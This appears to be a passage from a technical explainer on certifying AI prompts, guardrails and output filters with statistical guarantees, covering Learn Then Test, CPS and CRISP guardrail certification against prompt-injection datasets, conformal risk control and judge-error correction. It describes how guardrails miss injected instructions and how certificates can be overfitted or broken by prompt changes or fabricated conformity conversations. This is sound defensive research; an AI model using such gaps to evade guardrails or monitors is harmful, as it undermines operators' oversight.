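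Another option is to split the data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which deals with errors in mathematics, proves two guarantees. One covers a list of settings fixed in advance and uses the Bonferroni correction. The other covers a single setting chosen on development data and certified on separate data, without a correction. Suppose an operator has 20 prompts and 600 queries. Testing all 20 on all 600 queries gives a bound of about 1.0% for a prompt with no harmful replies. Choosing one prompt on 300 queries and certifying it on the other 300 gives the same bound. With more than 20 prompts, the even split gives a smaller bound for a prompt with no harmful replies, but the operator has no second candidate if the chosen prompt fails.

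Some versions of Learn Then Test replace the guarantee for the whole certified set with a weaker limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe prompts among those certified. Farzaneh and Simeone tested this, again on ordinary errors, with 100 prompts that a language model wrote for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The target was an error rate of at most 20%, with a false discovery rate of at most 10%, and the final choice was the shortest certified prompt. The guarantee does not cover that choice. If every certified set contained ten prompts and the shortest was always the only unsafe one, the false discovery rate would be 10%, but every deployed prompt would exceed the target error rate. An operator who will deploy one prompt should therefore use the stricter guarantee for the whole set.

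### Prompts written after seeing the results

The Bonferroni correction works for a list of prompts that the operator fixed before seeing any calibration results. It does not cover a 21st prompt written in response to the results for the first 20, even if the operator divides delta by 21.

Suppose a prompt leads to harmful replies on 5% of queries, including 15 of the 300 in the calibration set. The operator adds an instruction to refuse those 15 exact queries. The new prompt produces no harmful replies on the calibration set, so the upper bound on its harm rate, corrected for two prompts, is 1.2%. But those exact queries rarely come up again in deployment, so the harm rate there is still about 5%. The binomial formula assumes that the prompt does not depend on the calibration set, but this prompt lists queries taken from it. An optimizer does a milder version of the same thing whenever it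 rewrites a prompt to fix calibration errors.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be even with plenty of data. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst used both sets to find attributes that seemed related to the label, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's measured accuracy on the same held-out examples was over 63%.

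The safest remedy is to collect a fresh calibration set for every new prompt, but the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. An operator testing 20 successive prompts, each at the 0.0025 level against a target of 1%, would need 20 × 597, or 11,940, queries.

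Another remedy, which needs less data, is to limit what the prompt writer learns from the calibration data. Dwork and colleagues show that if what has been learned fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2^k different next steps, so the chance of an error grows by a factor of at most 2^k. If the prompt writer learns only whether each prompt passed or failed, there is one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on, for a total of about a million over 20 rounds. Correcting for a million prompts instead of 20 raises the requirement from 597 clean replies to 1,678, which is about a seventh of what using fresh data for each prompt would require.

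If the operator also stops at the first prompt that passes, the ordinary correction for 20 prompts is enough. Each new prompt is written only if all the earlier ones failed, so only one sequence of 20 prompts is possible. This works only if the operator sees no harm counts or failed examples along the way.

### CPS: writing first, certifying afterwards

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to guardrails, models that screen the text going into or out of an AI system. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge text and answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many commercial models return only their answer, without a numerical score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and has to change the prompt instead.

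The risk is the missed-attack rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail allows. A certificate for this rate does not directly limit harmful replies, because a missed attack may still fail against the model behind the guardrail. A guardrail that blocked everything would miss no attacks, so Jawad and colleagues also measure the benign pass rate, the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail allows.

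They randomly split each dataset into 20% for training, 60% for calibration and 20% for testing. Their simpler method, CPS (certified prompt search), draws 20 random samples from the training set and runs the GEPA optimizer on each. GEPA has a language model reflect on a prompt's errors before rewriting it. CPS then tests the 20 resulting prompts on the calibration attacks with the exact bound and the Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts that pass, it selects the one with the highest benign pass rate on the calibration set.

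The calibration data had no influence on the wording of the 20 prompts, so they form a fixed list. GEPA could therefore overfit the training data badly, or go through any number of drafts, without affecting the certificates.

Jawad and colleagues set delta to 0.10, so each of the 20 prompts has to pass at 0.005. The number of misses this allows depends on the size of the calibration set. BIPIA, a dataset of documents in which some contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, has 903 calibration attacks. For a target miss rate of 10%, a prompt may miss at most 67 of them, or 7.4%. Deepset, a smaller collection of direct attacks in user messages, has only 149, of which a prompt may miss at most 5, or 3.4%. A prompt with a true miss rate of 5%, half the target, would almost certainly pass on BIPIA but would pass only about 24% of the time on Deepset.

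Jawad and colleagues tested CPS in 12 prompt-injection settings, which combined these two datasets, two OpenAI models as judges (gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini), and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS certified no prompt in four of the settings. Two of these were on Deepset at the 10% target, where the small sample is a likely cause. With gpt-4o-mini, the 20 candidates included a prompt that missed only about 5% of the test attacks. CPS certified it at the 20% target but not at 10%.

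Sample size does not explain the other two failures, which were on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini at targets of 10% and 20%. GEPA had been maximizing average accuracy, and none of its 20 prompts caught enough attacks to be certified at either target. To fail at 20%, every prompt must have missed more than about 16% of the calibration attacks.

### CRISP and the Guess-and-Check interface

The second method, CRISP, uses the certification results to guide how it writes new prompts. It runs for 20 rounds and writes up to two new prompts in each. One is a rewrite of a certified prompt, meant to let through more harmless inputs. The other is a rewrite of an uncertified prompt, meant to catch more attacks. The rewriting model receives a few training examples that the old prompt got wrong and a few that it got right, but never a calibration example.

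CRISP reads the calibration attacks only through Guess-and-Check, a procedure by Rogers and colleagues that Jawad and colleagues adapt to upper bounds. For each new prompt it has three stages:

1. Guess: compute an upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If this bound is above the target, reject the prompt without using the calibration set.
2. Check: otherwise, compute the same kind of bound from the calibration attacks. If the training bound is higher, report the training bound. The search then learns nothing about the calibration data except that the check succeeded.
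3. Discretize: if the training bound is not higher, report the calibration miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin that more than makes up for the rounding. Record a failed check. If the available margin is too small for any rounding, end the search.

The training bound would guarantee nothing on its own, because the rewriting model had access to training examples. Guess-and-Check reports the training bound only when it is higher than the calibration bound. The rounded figure, with its margin, is also at least as high as the calibration bound. CRISP therefore never certifies a prompt that would fail the exact test on the calibration attacks.

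The remaining problem is that earlier calibration results influence later prompts. The solution is to count every prompt the search could have written. Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, the outcomes of the checks determine every later step. In principle, someone could draw a tree of all possible prompts before looking at the calibration data. A successful check leads to one next prompt, and a failed check leads to one possible prompt for each value on the grid. The calibration data determine which path the search takes through the tree but don't change the prompts in the tree.

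Each prompt in the tree is therefore fixed in advance, as the exact bound requires. Guess-and-Check gives each one a share of delta. After i checks, f of which failed, the next prompt's share is

delta × c(i) × c(f) / ν, where c(j) = 6 / (π² (j + 1)²)

The number ν counts the ways the earlier checks could have turned out. It is the number of ways to place f failures among i checks, multiplied by the number of grid values at each failure. The weights c(0), c(1), c(2) and so on add up to 1, so the shares of all prompts in the tree add up to at most delta. This is the same Bonferroni argument, with unequal shares and a much longer list of prompts.

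The shares shrink quickly. With a delta of 0.10 and no failed checks, CRISP tests the first prompt at 0.037, the second at 0.009, the third at 0.004 and the twentieth at less than 0.0001. CPS tests each of its 20 prompts at 0.005, so CRISP is more lenient for the first two checks and stricter from the third. A failed check reduces the shares much further. If the first check failed and the grid had 51 values, CRISP would test the second prompt at about 0.00005 rather than 0.009.

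A small training set limits the search further. Deepset has 58 training attacks. A prompt that catches all of them has a training bound of at most 10% only if its share of delta is at least 0.9^58, or about 0.0022. The share falls below that by the fifth check, so a CRISP run on Deepset at the 10% target can certify at most four prompts, however many rounds it has left.

### What the experiments found

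CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings. The table gives each selected prompt's missed-attack rate and benign pass rate on the test set.

| Judge and target | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | 6% missed, 84% passed | 2% missed, 58% passed | none certified | 2% missed, 83% passed |
| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | 12% missed, 86% passed | 11% missed, 86% passed | 5% missed, 97% passed | 13% missed, 95% passed |
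| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | 25% missed, 88% passed | 20% missed, 86% passed | 16% missed, 96% passed | 11% missed, 96% passed |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | none certified | 1% missed, 78% passed | none certified | 4% missed, 94% passed |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | none certified | 14% missed, 85% passed | 9% missed, 99% passed | 5% missed, 99% passed |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | 17% missed, 86% passed | 18% missed, 89% passed | 15% missed, 100% passed | 9% missed, 100% passed |

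Every certified prompt met its target on the test set. The certified prompts also all met a 30% target on two other datasets, where the guardrail screened replies for leaks of personal information or a confidential system prompt. The short prompt that all the searches started from missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini. Three optimizers that maximize average accuracy, including GEPA, produced prompts that missed 15% to 40% of the BIPIA attacks, depending on the optimizer and the judge.

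One split of the data can't show how often the procedure fails, so Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini. At the 20% target, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data. At the 30% target, all 50 splits produced a certified prompt that met the target. A delta of 0.10 allows about five failures in 50, so the procedure was more conservative than necessary. Missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the targets. The splits all came from the same pool of examples, so they are not 50 independent trials, and the test did not include CPS, the smaller datasets or the 10% target.

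CRISP produced a much less useful prompt at the strictest target. On BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini, its prompt certified at 10% let through only 58% of harmless documents, compared with 86% for its prompt certified at 30%. Blocking four in ten harmless documents would be unacceptable in many products. Most of this loss came from the search method rather than the target, since the CPS prompt certified at 10% let through 84%. CRISP probably did worse because it has to pass a bound based on the 301 training attacks before it can use the 903 calibration attacks. The smaller set gives a looser bound, so only very cautious prompts pass.

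It therefore makes sense to try CPS first and run CRISP only if CPS certifies nothing. Both methods can use the same calibration set if the operator gives each half of delta and withholds the details of the CPS results from CRISP. Long searches may not be necessary. In a separate run on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20% target, one rewrite produced a certified prompt. The benign pass rate on test data rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten, and CRISP selected the same prompt after 40 rounds as after ten.

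Jawad and colleagues also prove a loose bound on how far the selected prompt's benign pass rate can fall below the best rate among the certified prompts. For CPS on BIPIA, the bound is about 12 percentage points, with an additional failure probability of 0.05. The guarantee on missed attacks covers only single attempts by attacks like those in the calibration set, not attackers who try repeatedly.

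### Adaptive Learn Then Test: fixed prompts, new data

CRISP keeps the calibration set fixed and writes new prompts, while Adaptive Learn Then Test starts with a fixed list of prompts and tests them on queries that arrive over time. The operator wants to check the results along the way and stop once they are good enough, but doing so invalidates an ordinary p-value.

The method replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the prompt is unsafe. By Markov's inequality, an unsafe prompt has an e-value of 1/delta or more with probability at most delta, so a large e-value is evidence that the prompt is safe.

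Farzaneh and Simeone explain the construction as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the prompt is unsafe. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each reply with loss L, the wealth changes by the factor

1 + μ × (alpha − L)

where μ, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and 1/(1 − alpha). The bettor may change μ between queries but has to set it before seeing the next loss. If the prompt is unsafe, its average loss is above alpha, so each bet loses money on average. The expected wealth then never exceeds 1, whenever the bettor decides to stop, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. The operator can check after every reply and certify the prompt as soon as its wealth reaches that level. With N prompts, the Bonferroni correction raises the level to N/delta.

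With a target of 10%, a delta of 0.05 and a bet of 0.5, a harmless reply multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.55. A single prompt reaches the required wealth of 20 after 62 harmless replies in a row, whereas a test with a fixed sample size would need only 29. About 13 harmless replies make up for one harmful reply. Raising the bet to 1 reduces the number of harmless replies needed from 62 to 32, but a single harmful reply then removes 90% of the wealth.

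Adaptive Learn Then Test needs a larger sample, but it lets the operator decide during the test where to spend money. In each round, it chooses which prompts to run on the next queries, usually favoring those with the most wealth so far. It stops when it has certified as many prompts as the operator wants. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest this for operators who pay for every token and have hundreds of candidate prompts, since weak candidates use little of the budget. Their worked example of the adaptive method is about scheduling wireless traffic, so it does not show how much an operator would save on prompts.

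The betting argument also lets the operator add prompts during the test. A new prompt cannot depend on queries that have not yet arrived, so the operator can start it with a wealth of 1, give it its own share of delta, and test it only on those queries. Unlike CRISP, this method does not limit what the author may learn from earlier results, but each new prompt starts with no evidence. The method also requires the traffic to stay the same throughout the test.

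## Filtering replies with a calibrated threshold

An operator whose best prompt still produces too much harm can keep the prompt and filter the replies. A judge scores each reply, and the filter withholds any reply whose score is too high and usually sends a fixed refusal instead.

Suppose the filter releases a reply only if its judge score is below a threshold t. Lowering t withholds more replies and, if a refusal counts as harmless, never raises the loss on any query. The loss is therefore monotone in t, as conformal risk control requires.

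Calibration requires the judge's score and a loss for every reply. The judge's score is also available on live traffic, but the operator has the loss only for the calibration set. The loss should come from a more trustworthy source than the judge, such as a human rater. A yes-or-no loss is L(t) = 1 if the reply is harmful and the judge scores it below t, and L(t) = 0 otherwise.

### The rule and its proof

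Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold t that satisfies

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha

The added 1 is the largest possible loss. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the filter withholds everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next exchangeable case is at most alpha under this procedure.

With 300 calibration replies and a target of 5%, the filter may release at most 14 of the harmful ones, because (14 + 1)/301 is just under 5% and (15 + 1)/301 is above it. The operator sorts the harmful replies from lowest to highest judge score and sets t to the score of the fifteenth. The filter must also withhold replies that score exactly t, which matters when a judge gives only a few distinct scores, because many harmful replies may share the same one.

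*CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to the actions of an agent that operates phone apps. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action without being stopped.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the operator also knew the next query's loss at every threshold. Let t* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most alpha. The order of the cases doesn't affect t*, and under exchangeability each case is equally likely to be the next query. The expected loss on the next query at t* is therefore at most alpha.

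In practice, the operator doesn't know the next loss, so the rule sets it to 1, the worst possible value. The chosen threshold t is therefore at most t*. Since lowering the threshold never raises a loss, the expected loss at t is also at most alpha.

The rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for i.i.d. data and losses that vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, which is about 0.7 percentage points with 300 cases.

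The proof assumes the judge is fixed, so an operator who adjusts it after seeing the calibration replies needs a new calibration set, just as they would after adjusting the prompt.

### Why 1/301 is not a tighter bound than 1.0%

If none of the 300 replies is harmful, the left side of the rule is 1/301, or 0.33%. With 300 cases, the rule cannot meet a smaller target without withholding every reply. The exact upper bound for the same data, with a delta of 0.05, is 1.0%. The smaller number does not mean that conformal risk control uses the data more efficiently.

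If a useless judge gives every reply the same score, the filter has to release all replies or none. With a target of 1/301, it releases them all if the calibration set is clean, meaning it contains no harmful replies, and none otherwise. If 1% of the model's replies are harmful, only 4.9% of calibration sets will be clean, so the expected harm rate is 4.9% of 1%, or about 0.05%. The guarantee holds easily, but only because about 95% of operators get a filter that withholds everything. An operator who draws a clean set deploys a service with a harm rate of 1%, three times the target.

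The lack of a delta also matters at less extreme targets. At the 5% target, with i.i.d. data, no tied scores and an unfiltered harm rate above 5%, a filter that may release 14 harmful calibration replies will exceed the target in deployment for about 46% of calibration sets. An operator who wants a high-probability bound can instead use fixed sequence testing with the exact binomial test, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. This allows only eight harmful calibration replies, and the harm rate in deployment then exceeds 5% for about 3.4% of calibration sets.

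### When a stricter threshold can raise the loss

The last step of the proof fails if withholding a reply can be more harmful than sending it. This can happen when the filter replaces withheld replies with text from a second model, because that text may be harmful. It can also happen when the operator counts some refusals as harmful, such as a refusal to answer someone in a medical emergency.

Without the order, the rule can pick a setting that did well only by luck. Suppose there are 10,000 settings with independent results, each with a harm rate of 50%. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing no harm on ten calibration queries, so at least one almost certainly will. The rule would accept that setting for a target of 1/11, or about 9%, but its next reply would still have a 50% chance of being harmful.

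Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by having the operator replace each loss with the largest loss for that case at the same or any stricter threshold before applying the rule. However, the filter becomes very cautious if the original losses rise substantially as the threshold gets stricter.

The harm rate among released replies is an important quantity that lacks this order. The basic rule instead limits harmful released replies as a share of all queries. If the filter releases 100 of 1,000 replies and 10 of those 100 are harmful, the rate is 1% of all queries but 10% of released replies.

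Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies this problem for classifiers that may decline to answer. Applied to a filter, the loss is 1 for a harmful reply that gets through, 0 for a harmless one that gets through, and alpha for any withheld reply. The average loss is at most alpha exactly when at most a fraction alpha of the released replies are harmful. Withholding a harmless reply raises its loss from 0 to alpha, so a stricter threshold can increase the loss. The simple repair fails here because it raises every loss to at least alpha, and with the added 1, the left side of the rule then exceeds the target at every threshold.

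Angelopoulos shows that the guarantee can still hold approximately if the chosen threshold is stable, meaning that it barely changes when one case is removed. For alpha below one half, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

2 × (1 − alpha) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking of judge scores when one case drops out. With 300 cases, a 5% target and an average K of 3, the excess is at most 1.9 percentage points. The operator can estimate the average K by resampling the calibration set.

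The guarantee is weaker when the loss does not consistently rise or fall with the threshold. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) find in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that choosing among m thresholds can push the risk above the target by an amount of order √(log(m)/n). For 100 thresholds and 300 cases, this is about 0.12 before a constant factor, more than most operators would accept as the total harm rate. Learn Then Test is often a better choice here. For example, to limit the harm rate among released replies, an operator can apply the exact binomial bound to the calibration replies that pass each threshold and correct for the number of thresholds.

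A filter can meet any harm target by refusing everything, so an operator may also want to limit how often it intervenes. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets several thresholds in order of priority. For example, a system might refuse when a reply's unsafety score is too high, and otherwise add a warning when its uncertainty score is too high. The method bounds the expected loss from each intervention separately, while keeping the loss from replies released unchanged as low as it can. In a test with three constraints on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of queries and replies labelled for safety and helpfulness, each loss came close to its limit.

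### Conformal tail risk control

Chen and colleagues calibrate a filter to limit CVaR, the average loss in the worst tail, instead of the overall average. Their method also samples several replies to each query, so a toxic reply need not lead to a refusal. Calibration has four steps:

1. Sample many replies to each calibration query, and drop poor ones and near-duplicates. The rest are the candidates.
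2. Collect a human toxicity rating and a machine score for every candidate.
3. For each threshold, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it. The query's loss is the worst human rating among them, or zero if none remain.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the upper confidence bound on CVaR is at most alpha, both there and at every stricter threshold.

Raising the threshold can only add candidates, so the worst rating among them can never fall. The method requires this monotonic relationship. In deployment, the system may return any candidate below the threshold, because calibration used the worst rating among the candidates that pass. If none pass, it declines to answer. Despite the name, the guarantee is a high-probability one, holding with probability at least 1 − delta.

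The system uses the least compute when it samples one reply at a time and stops at the first that passes. If a share p of the model's replies to a query would pass, this takes 1/p samples on average. A few difficult queries can account for most of the samples. If half the replies pass for 90% of queries but only 2% pass for the rest, the average is 6.8 samples per query, although most queries need about two.

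Calibration also did not measure unlimited sampling. When no candidate passed during calibration, the method recorded a harmless refusal, but a system that keeps sampling would eventually return something. An operator should therefore stop at the number of samples used in calibration and decline if none passes.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 queries from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They generated 40 replies to each query with Llama 2 7B and kept at most 32 as candidates. They used 60% of the queries to set the threshold and 40% for testing. They set delta to 0.05, tried targets from 0.15 to 0.35, and computed CVaR over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of losses.

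These targets required substantial filtering. In a preliminary calculation, removing the most toxic 1% of scores left a tail risk of about 0.81. Removing 10% reduced it to about 0.36, and removing 20% to about 0.14.

All three versions of the bound kept the average measured CVaR within the target. The version based on a normal approximation, which is valid only asymptotically, needed the fewest samples per query. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Berk-Jones versions needed more samples because they withheld more replies.

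The "human" ratings in this experiment came from Detoxify, and the machine scores came from copies of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues had retrained on biased samples of comments. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the copy. Sampling became more efficient as the correlation rose, which is a useful result about the method. But because no people rated the replies, the experiment can't show whether people would find the released ones acceptable.

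### A certificate bounds the score it was computed on

In Chen and colleagues' method, a poor machine score makes the filter wasteful, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration losses measure how many bad replies get through. Errors in the other score, the loss, carry over directly to the guarantee.

The gap between certified and true harm can be large. If a judge catches 60% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, a prompt with a true harm rate of 1.5% would have a measured rate of 0.9%. With enough calibration data, the prompt would be falsely certified as having a harm rate of at most 1%, and adding more data would only make this error more likely.

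Human labels avoid this problem but are expensive. Rating every candidate in Chen and colleagues' calibration set would have taken up to 192,000 ratings. A cheaper approach is to have the judge label a large sample and people label a small one, then use the human labels to correct the judge.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this by estimating two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags. If the true harm rate is R, the judge flags a share

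FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

Substituting alpha for R gives the flagged rate that corresponds to the target. Feng and colleagues then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in both error rates and in the flagged rate, and certify the model if the judge's flagged rate is below the result. They tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and replies to unsafe queries. With a reliable judge, it certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test that used only the human labels.

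For rare harms, this correction can require more human labels than testing without the judge. Suppose the target is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. A prompt at the target would have a flagged rate of 5.85% and a completely harmless prompt would have one of 5%, so the operator has to know the FPR very precisely to tell them apart. By Feng and colleagues' formula, even the harmless prompt would need more than 1,700 human labels for a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, 299 clean human labels are enough. Feng and colleagues also warn that their method uses normal approximations, which become less accurate when failures are rare.

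Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge without estimating the two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small sample

Suppose the judge flags 5.5% of 10,000 replies. On 500 other replies, the judge flags 30 and people flag 8, so the judge's rate is 4.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting this difference from 5.5% gives a corrected harm rate of 1.1%. This method is right on average however biased the judge is, provided both samples come from the same traffic.

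The estimate's precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagreed on 26 of the 500 replies above, adding the judge would raise the standard error from 0.6 percentage points, from human labels alone, to about 1.0. If 20% of replies were harmful and the judge disagreed with people on 5% of replies, with no overall bias, adding the judge would reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.1.

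An operator rarely knows in advance which case applies. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) therefore uses the data to set the judge's weight. The method uses the betting argument behind Adaptive Learn Then Test, but each bet is on a corrected loss instead of a human label alone. It bets with several weights between 0 and 1 in parallel and shifts its wealth toward those that are winning. In a simulation with a true risk of 10%, the preferred weight was about 0.9 for a judge that agreed with people 99% of the time, 0.5 at 90% agreement, and 0 at 70%. The guarantee holds at any sample size, even with a bad judge.

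The main experiments measured ordinary errors, not harm. One used 150 human-labeled trivia questions to look for the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost no more than 10% of its performance on such questions. Versions chosen by the judge's labels alone exceeded that limit, and the overshoot grew as the judge got worse. The corrected method stayed within the limit. In another experiment, with 25 candidate prompts and 200 human-labeled examples, the corrected method found shorter acceptable prompts than either human labels alone or a correction that always gave the judge full weight.

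### Conformal Arbitrage: a helpful model and a cautious one

A system can hand difficult queries to a more cautious model instead of refusing them. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when to hand a query over.

The helpful model scores a fixed list of possible replies, and the system keeps those within λ of the top score. It then returns the kept reply that the cautious model scores highest. The loss is the cautious model's highest score on the full list minus its highest score among the kept replies. A larger λ keeps more replies, so the loss never increases as λ grows. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that meets the target.

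For the safety experiment, Overman and Bayati selected 3,552 queries from PKU-SafeRLHF for which annotators had found one of two replies more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety, scored helpfulness. The cautious "model" was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label in the dataset, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each of 30 runs used 500 queries for calibration and 500 for evaluation. Excess severity is the average number of points by which the chosen reply's severity exceeded that of the safer one.

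| Target for excess severity | Measured excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Sent to the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model only | 0.68 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 39% | 52% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 27% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 21% | 92% |
| Cautious rule only | 0.00 | 16% | 100% |

The average across runs stayed below every target, as the theory requires. Individual runs varied, and the guarantee has no delta, so it doesn't limit how often a run exceeds the target. At the 0.40 target the standard deviation was 0.064, so if the results were roughly bell-shaped, more than a third of runs exceeded the target.

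Conformal Arbitrage chose the more helpful reply only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random routing between the model and the rule. The gain may have been small partly because GPT-4.1 predicted the annotators' preferences poorly. Its choices matched theirs on 52% of these queries, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Overman and Bayati also used the method to save money on TruthfulQA, which uses multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to measure factual errors, not harm. The small model GPT-4.1 nano answered 56% correctly at $0.03 per 1,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 83% correctly at $0.62. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10 percentage points, using the two models together gave 77% accuracy at $0.41, about 3 points better than random routing at the same cost.

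Both experiments used a fixed list of answers, and Overman and Bayati say that free text would need specially designed losses. In the safety experiment, the cautious rule could also use the correct severity labels, which a live chatbot would not have. An operator would have to replace those labels with a judge's scores, and the guarantee would then limit excess severity as that judge measures it.

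## Using a certificate under a different system prompt

Operators edit their prompts after launch, and a company that sells access to a model may want one certificate to cover prompts its customers have not written yet. In both cases, nobody has calibrated the prompt in use. In the earlier sections, deliberate wording affected a certificate only if the prompt's author had learned something from the calibration losses. Here the certificate can be wrong even if the author never saw those losses, because it bounds the risk of a different prompt.

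### One threshold under three templates

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a threshold calibrated under one prompt is used under another. The system answers a multiple-choice question if the model's uncertainty score is low enough and declines otherwise. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, and the risk is the error rate among answered questions, so the experiment measures ordinary errors rather than harm.

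Salem and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-option science questions from school tests. They used half of the questions, about 586, for calibration and the rest for testing. With a target of 10% and a delta of 0.05, they chose the loosest threshold whose exact binomial bound met the target. They calibrated the threshold under a default template with worked examples, then used it under two other templates, one written in formal academic language and one with an instruction to reason step by step.

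| Template | Error rate, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Error rate, recalibrated | Questions answered, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

The formal wording made almost no difference, but the reasoning template raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. With about 395 answered test questions, the measured rate would typically vary by only about 2 percentage points by chance.

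Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the model spreading its probability over several reasoning steps before it settles on an answer under the reasoning template, which raises the uncertainty score even for correct answers. That explains why the system answered fewer questions, but not why it made more errors. It answered 6.3% of all questions wrongly under the default template (7.3% of the 87% it answered) and 13.7% under the reasoning template, despite answering fewer questions. Either the model made more mistakes under the reasoning template, or its score separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

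Even with the prompt unchanged, the threshold missed the target in 11% of 500 random splits, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. Noise in the test error rate probably contributed, as did choosing the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. These problems are too small to explain an error rate of 20.3%.

An operator would have had trouble predicting this result from the prompt's wording, since many people expect step-by-step reasoning to reduce mistakes. Similarly, in the chatbot experiment described earlier, two friendly and nearly interchangeable prompts fell on opposite sides of the toxicity limit.

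### Why reweighting the queries does not help

When calibration data no longer match deployment, the standard statistical correction is to weight each calibration query by its frequency in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. This works for covariate shift, where the mix of queries changes but the expected loss on each query stays the same.

A new prompt does the opposite. Write ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss on query q under prompt p. The prompt's risk is the average over the traffic:

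R(p) = E[ℓ(p, q)]

Changing the prompt changes ℓ but not the distribution of q, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the estimate unchanged. Suppose 10% of queries ask about medicines, 5% of the replies to them are harmful, and no other replies are harmful, so the harm rate is 0.5%. The operator then adds an instruction to always name a specific dose, and 40% of the replies about medicines become harmful. The harm rate is now 4%, but the reweighted estimate from the calibration data is still 0.5%.

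Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested the effect of such a change on a method that returns a set of answer options and aims to include the correct one 90% of the time. They calibrated the method on models answering multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. They again measured correctness rather than harm.

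Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, coverage (the share of sets containing the correct answer) fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, the correct answer dropped out of the set on 19.8% of questions and entered it on 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. When each model had its own threshold, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. A conversation in which everyone gave the right answer raised coverage to about 94%.

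Treating the prompt as part of the query does not make the weights usable. Each weight would be the frequency of a prompt-query pair in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration, but the calibration set contains no pairs with the new prompt, so the division is by zero. Hu and Su face a further obstacle in their setting, where an attacker writes the conversation and can change it at any time, so there is no fixed distribution for the numerator. An operator who changes a prompt is better placed, because the new prompt is known before launch.

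### Recalibrating under the new prompt

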